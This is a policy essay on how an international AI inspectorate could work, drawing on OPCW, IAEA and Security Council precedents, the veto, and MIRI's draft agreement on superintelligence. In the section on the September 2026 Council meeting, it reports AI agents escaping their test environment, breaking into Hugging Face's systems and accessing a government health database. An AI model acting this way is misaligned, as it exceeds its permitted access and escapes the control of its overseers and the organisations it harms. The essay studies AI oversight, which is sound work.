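States can also write vetoes into treaties and treaty bodies. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum of 65 states in Geneva, takes all its decisions by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the nuclear test ban negotiations of 1996. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also work by consensus, which is one reason the convention still has no inspectors. The draft AI agreement from MIRI contains a unanimity rule. The OPCW's members seek consensus first but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they don't reach it. Without that provision, Russia could have stopped the 2018 decision.

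After losing that vote, Russia opposed the OPCW's 2019 budget, which included money for the new investigators. Members approved it in November 2018 by 99 votes to 27. A large contributor can do more damage by withholding its payments than by voting against a budget, especially if it pays more than a fifth of the total, as the United States does at the OPCW.

The United States used its influence to remove the OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in 2002. Members had unanimously reappointed him two years earlier, for a term that ran until 2005. American officials accused Bustani of mismanagement. He believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was considering an invasion. The organization was short of money, and the United States had reportedly threatened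 to withhold its contribution if Bustani stayed.

A motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March 2002. The United States then obtained a special session of all the member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7. Another 43 abstained. Because abstentions did not count towards the two-thirds requirement, the votes of fewer than half of those taking part were enough. In 2003 a tribunal for the staff of international organizations ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation, but he did not get his job back.

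In Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), the British government noted that the 2018 session on Syria was the first a member state had requested since 2002. The United States had thus used the same procedure to dismiss Bustani that later overcame Russian opposition in 2018. An AI treaty could protect its chief inspector better by allowing dismissal only for serious misconduct, after an independent panel had examined the evidence. It could also require a majority of all members to vote for dismissal, so that a government could not remove the inspector by persuading others to abstain.

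## Inspecting the United States and China

Russia and China could not veto snapback because both had accepted the rule ten years earlier. An AI inspectorate would need similar acceptance from the United States and China, because each can veto a Council resolution and together they have most of what the inspectors would want to see.

### Where the laboratories and chips are

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) counted 2,708 named contributors to six well-known AI models. About 80 per cent worked on models from three American companies (OpenAI, Google and Meta), and the rest on models from three Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot). The count omits Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little about their staff, so the American share is probably higher.

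Computing power is similarly concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in the paper's dataset in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the split is approximate.

Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, they estimate that the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Inspectors who could enter every country except these two would therefore examine models well behind the frontier.

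Some American computing is abroad, for example in data centres that American companies are building in the United Arab Emirates. The Council could order the host government to admit inspectors, but the United States could veto that order too.

### The permanent-member argument

The case against using the Council for this purpose has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Without a treaty, only a Council decision under Chapter VII can oblige an unwilling state to admit inspectors.
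2. Any permanent member can veto such a decision.
3. The United States and China would each veto an order to inspect its own laboratories.
4. The Council therefore cannot impose inspection on either of them.

In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, in a case about South Africa's presence in Namibia, that Article 25 of the UN Charter can make Security Council decisions binding outside Chapter VII as well. Article 27 restricts voting on some of those decisions. Under Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The great powers agreed on this compromise at Yalta in 1945, but it does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member may vote on sanctions or compulsory inspections aimed at itself.

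An attempt to bring an AI inspection under Chapter VI would probably fail. Article 34 lets the Council investigate any dispute that could endanger peace. If China formally accused the United States of hiding a dangerous training run, the Council could treat the accusation as a dispute and require both countries to abstain from the vote on an investigation. But Council members would first have to agree that there was a dispute and that the United States was a party to it, and lawyers disagree about whether an Article 34 investigation obliges a state to admit investigators. Governments have also mostly stopped observing the abstention rule. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Norway objected that Russia should have abstained, but the veto stood.

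The second premise has an exception for procedural votes. In September 1959 the Council sent a four-member subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos. The Council's president ruled that the vote was procedural, so the Soviet Union's vote against did not count as a veto. But the subcommittee could only hear statements and gather information, and Laos had asked the UN for help. The Council might create an AI study group this way, but it could not plausibly call an order to open American data centres procedural. Amending the Charter to limit the veto would not help either, because Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment.

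### Consent and pressure

The third premise is a political forecast and could be wrong. Permanent members sometimes bind themselves. The United States and China both voted for Resolution 1540, which applies to them as much as to any other state. A resolution could require every state with data centres above a certain size to admit inspectors, and the two countries might both accept this if each feared the other's secret projects more than inspection.

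A cautious government would still hesitate to consent through the Council. It could leave a treaty by giving notice, but its rival could use the reverse veto to keep an open-ended inspectorate running after the government had changed its mind. If the government asked for an end date instead, its rival could end the inspections by refusing to renew them.

A country that agreed to inspections would not necessarily have agreed to be punished for obstructing them. If American guards turned the inspectors away, the United States could veto any sanctions, unless it had agreed in advance to automatic penalties like snapback sanctions.

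Other governments can also press a permanent member to abstain. This worked in March 2005, when the Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court. The United States opposed the court but did not want to protect the Sudanese government, so it abstained. In return it obtained a clause that shielded American personnel, and those of other states outside the court, from prosecution for acts in Sudan. The episode is only mildly encouraging for AI inspectors. The pressure succeeded because the resolution concerned another country, and the United States still secured an exemption for its own citizens.

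Formal efforts to restrain the veto are weaker. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The debate may embarrass that government but does not overturn its vote. More than 120 states have signed a code of conduct that asks Council members not to vote against credible action on mass atrocities, but the code does not cover AI. France and the United Kingdom have signed it, but China, Russia and the United States have not.

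Financial pressure can restrain a permanent member even when it vetoes Council action. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council drafts on their intervention in Egypt, then halted it within days, largely because the United States refused to support the pound. No country has comparable leverage over the United States today. The United States has some leverage over China through advanced chips, and China has some over the United States through rare earths, so an arrangement between the two is more likely than one imposed by the rest of the world.

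### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The United States and China had a chance to state their positions in September 2026, when France, as Council president for the month, called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI before, but never held a meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

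France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this rationale would put AI within the Council's remit. A narrow danger of this kind would also be the easiest basis for the Council to find a threat to the peace, although France did not obtain such a finding.

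The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had told the Council much the same a year earlier, when the United States said it would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Gold (2026) reported that week in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

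On 24 November, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework based on broad agreement. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech, he also criticized exclusive technological blocs and pressure on countries to choose sides. Fu invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had initiated in Shanghai and which he called the first intergovernmental organization for AI.

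The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That falls well short of agreeing to admit inspectors, and Xinhua's accounts of the two speeches mention no inspections. China also risked little by supporting UN governance in general terms, because American opposition made a binding proposal unlikely. Its position would be clearer if someone proposed a draft that opened Chinese data centres to foreign staff.

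The outside speakers were more specific than most governments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their requests:

- Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
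- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for sharing information about threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests and systems for verifying states' commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share complete records of what their agents do.

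Bengio also called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to Stanciuc. Amodei's verification systems come closest to an inspectorate, but Xinhua does not report that any of the four asked the Council to create one. Most of their requests concerned standards and incident reports, which a government can accept without letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

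The United States and China agreed on one such measure that same week, outside the UN. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the proposal did not include American export controls on chips.

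At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements side by side. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

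Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

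The channel relies on each government to report its own incidents, and neither can check whether the other has left something out. It is still useful because a warning about an escaped agent could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel also shows that the United States objects less to exchanging information with China than to giving an international body authority over American companies.

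### How treaties treat the permanent members

A treaty still requires governments' consent, but it lets them negotiate what they consent to. The permanent members have negotiated very different terms for nuclear and chemical weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts its five nuclear-weapon states, which exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, from compulsory inspections. The same five states hold the permanent seats on the Security Council.

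West Germany and Japan, among others, worried that inspections would put their civilian nuclear industries at a disadvantage. To reassure them, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA. All five nuclear-weapon states later signed **voluntary offer agreements**, under which the state lists the facilities it is willing to open and the agency chooses which to inspect. The American list has more than 200 entries and excludes sites with direct national security significance. The IAEA has inspected very few of the listed facilities, because finding civilian uranium in a country that openly has nuclear weapons would reveal little. China's agreement has been in force since 1989.

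The Chemical Weapons Convention has no privileged class of members. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined, declared their chemical plants and accepted routine inspections. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States almost 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the world's declared stockpile. OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction of both stockpiles. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, each several years after the convention's final deadline of 2012. Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned about 241 inspections of chemical industry sites a year across all its members. China's government says the country has received more than 500 OPCW inspections, including visits to sites where Japan's army abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War.

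Foreign inspectors thus worked at American army depots and Chinese factories for years, which shows that great powers sometimes accept international inspection. But the United States limited its consent in its own laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The Senate had already made its approval of the treaty conditional on no samples leaving the country for analysis. If a site's owner objects to an inspection, the government needs a search warrant, and for a challenge inspection it must show probable cause.

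No president is known to have used the power to refuse an inspection, but it has weakened the convention because other members can cite the American law if they want a similar exception. The rule on samples also means that an American laboratory would analyse any evidence against the United States. Congress could attach the same conditions to an AI treaty. A ban on taking data out of the country might be reasonable, since it would protect model weights from theft, but a presidential right to refuse would let the United States keep inspectors out of the laboratory they most wanted to see.

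The permanent members accepted equal treatment for chemical weapons partly because they no longer valued them much. In 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its stockpile. Frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons, since the leading states see it as a source of power and do not want to give it up. If the nuclear bargain is the better guide, an AI treaty would require inspections in every country except the leading AI states, where they are most needed.

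### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 tries to avoid this outcome by putting the United States and China in charge. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

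- A training run of more than 10²⁴ operations is forbidden.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs advance approval, and inspectors may monitor it.
- Further training of an existing model is forbidden above 10²³ operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the maximum permitted training compute. The chip limit is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that rate, which is realistic for training, they would reach the approval threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the banned level.

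An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. All its active decisions require consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors data centres and reviews training runs. The council appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and any council member can veto the body's decisions. Other countries may join the agreement and send representatives to some of its divisions, but they have no vote on the council unless its members admit them.

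The requirement for both powers to agree has opposite effects on different decisions, depending on what happens when they disagree.

| Decision | Who must agree | Result if one power refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A training run that needs approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The training does not start |
| A challenge inspection | The United States and China | There is no inspection |
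| Keeping an emergency change to the limits after 30 days | The United States and China | The old limit returns |
| Dismissing the Director-General | The United States and China | The Director-General stays |
| Amending the agreement | The United States and China | The text stays the same |
| Withdrawal | Nobody else | The state leaves after 12 months |

The rule on training runs is the draft's most original feature. Inspectors from both countries must be physically present and approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only permitted techniques. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company's project, and vice versa. A Security Council veto usually protects a permanent member from interference, but this one lets each power interfere with the other. Either could abuse it by refusing harmless projects to hold its rival back, though the rival could retaliate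 in the same way.

Challenge inspections would be much easier to block. Any party could request one, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours once the Executive Council approved it. Other parties' officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site, which closes a gap in the chemical weapons rules. But Article X of the draft requires consensus for approval and does not exclude the accused state from the decision. If China suspected a hidden training run in Texas, the United States would have to approve the inspection of its own site. Both countries would also have to approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a vote stops it, and the accused state cannot take part in that vote.

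The same problem affects changes to the limits. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a training run just below the banned level could produce a model that would once have required about nine times as much computing. The Director-General could lower the limit at once in an emergency, but either power could restore the old one after 30 days by withholding its approval.

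The draft compensates for this with routine monitoring, which does not depend on anyone making an accusation. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips in declared facilities, and the technical body could order a facility to switch off any hardware it could not verify. Monitoring of military and intelligence sites could be less intrusive. The United States and China would also each run their own intelligence effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. UNMOVIC's design, by contrast, kept governments from using inspectors to gather intelligence. Two rivals that trust only their own analysts may find the draft's arrangement more reassuring than neutral inspectors, but a third country would have good reason to worry about what the Americans and Chinese did with its data.

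Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a UN member, and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Under MIRI's *Summary*, a state suspected of a violation would have five days to answer questions, and the Executive Council could then require more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Since those decisions need consensus, the United States and China could each block a penalty against itself. Individual parties could still act on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, through trade restrictions, an appeal to the UN Security Council or, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks. A threat to attack a small country's data centre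 might be credible, but attacks between two nuclear powers would be extremely dangerous, so the more realistic sanction would be for the wronged state to stop restraining its own AI development.

A state could also leave on twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate while the technical body and the Executive Council tried to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. But if the United States gave notice, it would still sit on the Executive Council and could veto measures against itself. China would have a year's warning, four times what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, but no reliable way to stop an American project at the end of that year.

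Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was concerned enough in 2025 to accept the draft. MIRI proposes working toward it in stages, with public commitments and limited exchanges of information in the first, and secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs in the second. The incident channel announced in September resembles a small part of the second stage, though the two governments have not said they intend to go further.

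A treaty between great powers can work without a veto over challenge inspections. New START allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without the other's approval, and they carried out 328 in total. MIRI's draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. That limit could become a quota that each power may use without facing a veto. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

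## Treaty agencies carrying out Security Council mandates

The Security Council can order a state to admit inspectors, but it has had no weapons inspectorate of its own since it closed UNMOVIC in 2007. Treaty agencies have inspectors, laboratories and budgets, but they need a state's consent to use them on its territory. The Council has several times asked a treaty agency to carry out a task in one country and ordered that country to cooperate. An agency given such a task is called a mandated agency.

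If the Security Council withdraws a treaty agency's mandate, the agency returns to its ordinary work, whereas a body the Council created, such as UNSCOM, does not outlast its mandate. Under such a mandate, the Council may also oblige the inspected state to accept more than it agreed to when it joined the agency's treaty.

The Council's order binds the state rather than the agency. The IAEA is a separate organization that works with the UN under a 1957 agreement, so the Council "requests" the agency's Director General to act. The agency's members still control its money and can give the Director General further instructions.

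### The IAEA's Iraq Action Team

In 1991 the Council gave the nuclear work in Iraq to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, rather than to the agency's Board. Blix set up an Iraq Action Team outside the department that ran ordinary inspections. The team removed or destroyed nuclear weapons equipment and monitored what remained, and Blix reported its findings to the Council. Blix kept the Board informed, but the Board did not direct the team, according to an IAEA report to its General Conference.

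Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM at the time, explains this arrangement in the SIPRI essay. He thought the General Conference and the Board could not adapt to daily operations of this kind. The inspectors were also likely to find weapons design information that could help other countries build a bomb if it leaked. An AI agency that recruited from all its member states would run the same risk of leaks with model weights.

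The Action Team could not choose undeclared sites to inspect by itself, because UNSCOM had to designate them. Resolution 715 confirmed that UNSCOM would go on "designating additional locations for inspection and overflights" (UN Security Council). According to Ekéus, the Council had committed itself to respecting Iraq's sovereignty and did not want a technical agency to decide where to intrude. The Council gave that decision to UNSCOM, its own subsidiary organ, which could answer to it for the political consequences.

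Iraq had been under a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1972 (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). Even so, the Action Team discovered several secret methods of enriching uranium and attempts to separate plutonium, none of which ordinary inspectors had detected. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that those inspectors visited regularly to check declared material, but they had no routine right to search the other buildings. In 1995 Iraq also admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

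These discoveries changed inspections in other countries. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, cites an agency paper in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008) saying that before 1991, the prevailing view was that a state's nuclear work before its safeguards agreement took effect was not the agency's concern. After the discoveries, the Board endorsed the agency's right and duty to look for undeclared activities, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol. Under the new approach, analysts wrote a report on each state that combined inspection results with satellite images and trade data, and worked out how the state would most likely divert material if it wanted a weapon. The agency also went from 14 remote monitoring systems in 2000 to 86 in 2004, according to Goldschmidt's *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2006). As a permanent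 agency, the IAEA could apply elsewhere what it had learned in Iraq, whereas UNMOVIC's expertise largely dispersed when the Council closed it.

Ekéus nevertheless prefers a Security Council body for weapons work and credits experienced specialists from outside the IAEA's safeguards system with much of the success in Iraq.

The case for the IAEA rests on its nuclear expertise and its permanence. On 7 March 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme (United Nations). He also reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Both findings were correct and contradicted the American case for war.

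The IAEA's treaty rights also outlasted its Council mandate. While Iraq was shutting out UNMOVIC and the Action Team, it let the IAEA check the declared uranium at Tuwaitha each January from 2000, under the 1972 safeguards agreement. In 2007, Resolution 1762 ended both UNMOVIC and the IAEA's special mandate but left the safeguards agreement in force. The January visits were too narrow to reveal a secret programme, but they show that a government may honour a treaty while it defies the Council.

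Ekéus is right that ordinary safeguards had failed in Iraq. But the Action Team belonged to the same agency that ran those safeguards, and it succeeded once it had wider powers and weapons specialists. This suggests an AI agency could do intrusive work if the Council gave it the authority and it could hire the right people quickly.

### Faster access in Syria in 2013

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. On 14 September Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention would take effect for Syria a month later. Its usual timetable was too slow for the plan, so on 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted special rules. The Security Council endorsed them unanimously the same day in Resolution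 2118 and obliged Syria to comply.

| | Under the convention | Under the 2013 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring weapons | Within 30 days after the convention takes effect for the state | Within seven days of the OPCW decision |
| Start of inspections | After the state's declaration | By 1 October 2013, before the convention took effect for Syria |
| Undeclared sites | A member must request a challenge inspection | Inspectors visit any site that a member links to the weapons programme, unless the Director-General finds this unwarranted or consultations settle the matter |
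| Limits on access | The host may use managed access | Syria must give "immediate and unfettered" access to any site |

Inspectors arrived on 1 October and had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites by the end of the month. Fighting kept them from the other two. By then, Syria had made its declared production equipment unusable, and the last of its declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

The OPCW decision supplied procedures and staff, and the Council resolution made the procedures binding before Syria's treaty duties began. Both depended on Syria's consent, which it gave under an American threat and with Russian encouragement. Syria's declaration remained incomplete despite the wider access, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. For AI, the case is good evidence that an existing agency can start work within days when a government has agreed to cooperate, but weaker evidence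 that a mandate will reveal what the government still wants to hide.

### Verifying the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal was a political agreement, not a treaty, between Iran and six other governments, with the European Union also taking part. It created no inspectorate. In Resolution 2231, the Security Council asked the IAEA's Director General to verify that Iran was keeping its commitments, and the agency's Board authorized the work.

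Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to accept further monitoring, including daily access to its main enrichment plant at Natanz on request. The deal also set a deadline for resolving disputes over undeclared sites, which the protocol lacks. Iran and the agency had 14 days to reach agreement. A joint commission of the deal's eight participants then had seven days to recommend a solution, and Iran had three days to carry it out, making 24 days in all. A recommendation needed only five votes, so no single government could block it, and the United States, the European Union and the three European governments could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. In an AI inspection, 24 days would be a long time in which to hide computer files.

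The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was respecting the nuclear deal's main limits, until Iran began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring. The agency's special access depended on the deal, which it had no means of preserving.

### Two views of the mandate after snapback

After the old UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, governments disagreed about what the IAEA was supposed to do. In *Letter dated 30 October 2025 from the Permanent Representatives of China, Iran and Russia*, Fu, Iravani and Nebenzia (2025) forwarded a joint letter arguing that the Director General's mandate to report under Resolution 2231 had lapsed with the resolution, and that the item had automatically left the Board's agenda.

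The majority of the IAEA's Board disagreed. On 20 November, it adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution that treats six older Security Council resolutions as back in force, along with their requests to the agency. The resolution asks the Director General to report quarterly on Iran's uranium, including its location, quantity and enrichment level, and to send the same reports to the Security Council. The *U.S. Statement* to the Board had called for "a clear and comprehensive mandate" of this kind.

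The Board could therefore restore the reporting by majority vote while the Council remained divided. By contrast, the Council's own panel of experts on Iran, which snapback had revived, never received new members. Russia and China could dispute the mandate but could not stop the agency from reporting, which is a considerable advantage of using a treaty agency.

In July 2026 they also tried to stop the Council from hearing a briefing on Iran. The agenda vote was procedural, so neither could veto it, and they lost 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UN Transcripts.

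### Access to Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026

The mandate did not restore access. After Israel attacked in June 2025, the agency stopped all field work in Iran for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA, 2025). Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

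In July, DiCarlo told the Council that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had lost continuity of knowledge at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities (DiCarlo 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*). Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of what material and equipment a state has and where it is, built from visits, cameras and seals. The IAEA judged that it could not recover the missing part. Any AI inspectorate that tracked chips would face the same risk, because a few months without access could leave it unable to say where they had gone.

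Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such report on Iran in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight abstained, and China, Niger and Russia voted against. Observers saw the move as largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto any sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

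Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Najafi has a point about how the disruption began, since the agency withdrew its inspectors during the bombing. His argument is weaker as an explanation for Iran's refusal in November 2026, when, according to four Western governments, Grossi saw no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return.

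The United States and Iran were at war for much of 2026, but both again accepted a role for the IAEA. In a memorandum signed on 17 June, they agreed that Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

In Iraq, Syria and Iran, the Council had to negotiate a new mandate after a crisis had begun. Goldschmidt wanted it to set the terms beforehand, in a Chapter VII resolution that named no country. Under the 2006 version, if the IAEA found that a state had broken its safeguards agreement, three measures would follow automatically:

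- Inspectors could see any relevant place, person or data at any time, until the agency concluded that the state had declared everything.
- The state would have 60 days to sign another safeguards agreement, of an older type that remains in force if the state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- The state would suspend uranium enrichment and similar work for ten years, and the Council could extend the suspension.

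The 60-day rule addresses a gap in the treaty. A standard safeguards agreement ends when a state leaves the treaty, so a government could build a nuclear industry with foreign help, withdraw, and keep the equipment free of inspections. The older agreements cover particular materials and facilities until the IAEA decides they no longer need safeguards.

Goldschmidt (2007), in *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime*, also proposed a separate resolution declaring in advance that leaving the treaty after a breach is a threat to international peace. A state that withdrew after a breach would have to give up nuclear material and equipment it had obtained under its safeguards agreement.

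The 2008 paper contains a draft resolution and a model protocol with the new inspection powers. A state would have to admit inspectors and produce people and documents within 24 hours. Inspectors could record interviews, examine original documents, bring their own interpreters and open an office in the country. Goldschmidt based these powers on the agency's difficulties in Iran. In early 2003 Iran refused inspectors entry to a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company, saying it had no keys. The inspectors got full access in May but could not take samples until August, after Iran had considerably altered the premises. At the Parchin military site in 2005, Iran let them choose one of four areas and visit five buildings there.

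Under the 2006 version, the agency's finding would have been enough to widen its powers, but under the 2007 and 2008 versions the Council would first have to adopt a further resolution on the state concerned. The draft says that the Council "shall forthwith adopt" this resolution, but Goldschmidt acknowledged that any permanent member could still veto it. The change probably made the proposal easier for the permanent members to accept, but it removed the main benefit. A state with a protector on the Council could expect the same help as before, although the Council would at least have to discuss its case promptly.

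### Objections to the proposal

Some governments would object, as they did before Resolution 1540, that the Council is not a legislature. Goldschmidt replied that states would never agree to amend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the new rules would affect only states that broke their agreements or left the treaty. This is a better answer to the complaint about burdening innocent states than to the one about who makes the rules.

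Others thought that the Council should not decide on sanctions before a particular case arose. Goldschmidt described the suspension of enrichment as a precaution, similar to probation, and denied that extra inspections were a sanction. He conceded that taking away a state's equipment was "a more delicate point". A government that had spent billions on an enrichment plant would probably see such a precaution as little different from a penalty.

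Automatic consequences might also make the IAEA's Board more reluctant to find a breach. Goldschmidt expected the opposite, because no state has a veto on the Board and governments would know that a finding led to more inspections rather than to economic sanctions. He thought that under such a rule the Board would have reported Iran in November 2003 rather than in February 2006. The delay was partly political, since France, Germany and the United Kingdom had put off a report in return for Iran's voluntary suspension of enrichment. But recent events strengthen the objection. The Board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing the country the next day. Board members may now hesitate to find a breach because they fear how a third country will respond, and a Council resolution on inspections could not remove that fear.

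Critics also worried that states would be less willing to confess. Goldschmidt pointed to Libya, which admitted to a secret weapons programme in 2003 and cooperated fully. The Board reported Libya to the Council "for information purposes only", and the Council praised its cooperation and imposed no penalty. Another objection was that nobody had defined a reportable breach. Goldschmidt answered that inspectors and the Director General should judge each case because they know the facts best. That would give the Director General a great deal of influence, and governments would fight harder over the appointment.

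The Council has adopted none of these drafts. *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (Goldschmidt, 2020) still argued for preventive measures against withdrawal fourteen years after the first draft.

### A standing resolution for an AI agency

Suppose states found an AI agency by treaty, with a board that decides by majority. The Security Council could adopt a resolution that takes effect whenever the board finds a member in breach. Inspectors could then enter any data centre in that country at short notice, interview engineers and copy training records. The government would have to order its companies to preserve those records from the day of the finding. Monitoring of the country's declared chips would continue even if the country left the treaty.

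The design would reach some states much better than others, and the result depends on which of Goldschmidt's versions the drafters followed.

| State under suspicion | Powers follow the board's finding | The Council must vote again |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty member without an ally among the permanent members | Must admit inspectors at once | Must admit them if nine Council members agree and none of the five vetoes |
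| Treaty member with such an ally | Must admit inspectors, but the ally can veto sanctions if it refuses | The ally can veto the inspection powers |
| State outside the treaty | Not covered, because it cannot breach a treaty it never joined | Not covered without a separate Council order |
| The United States or China, as a treaty member | Covered only if it let the resolution pass without an exemption for itself | Can veto any measure against itself |

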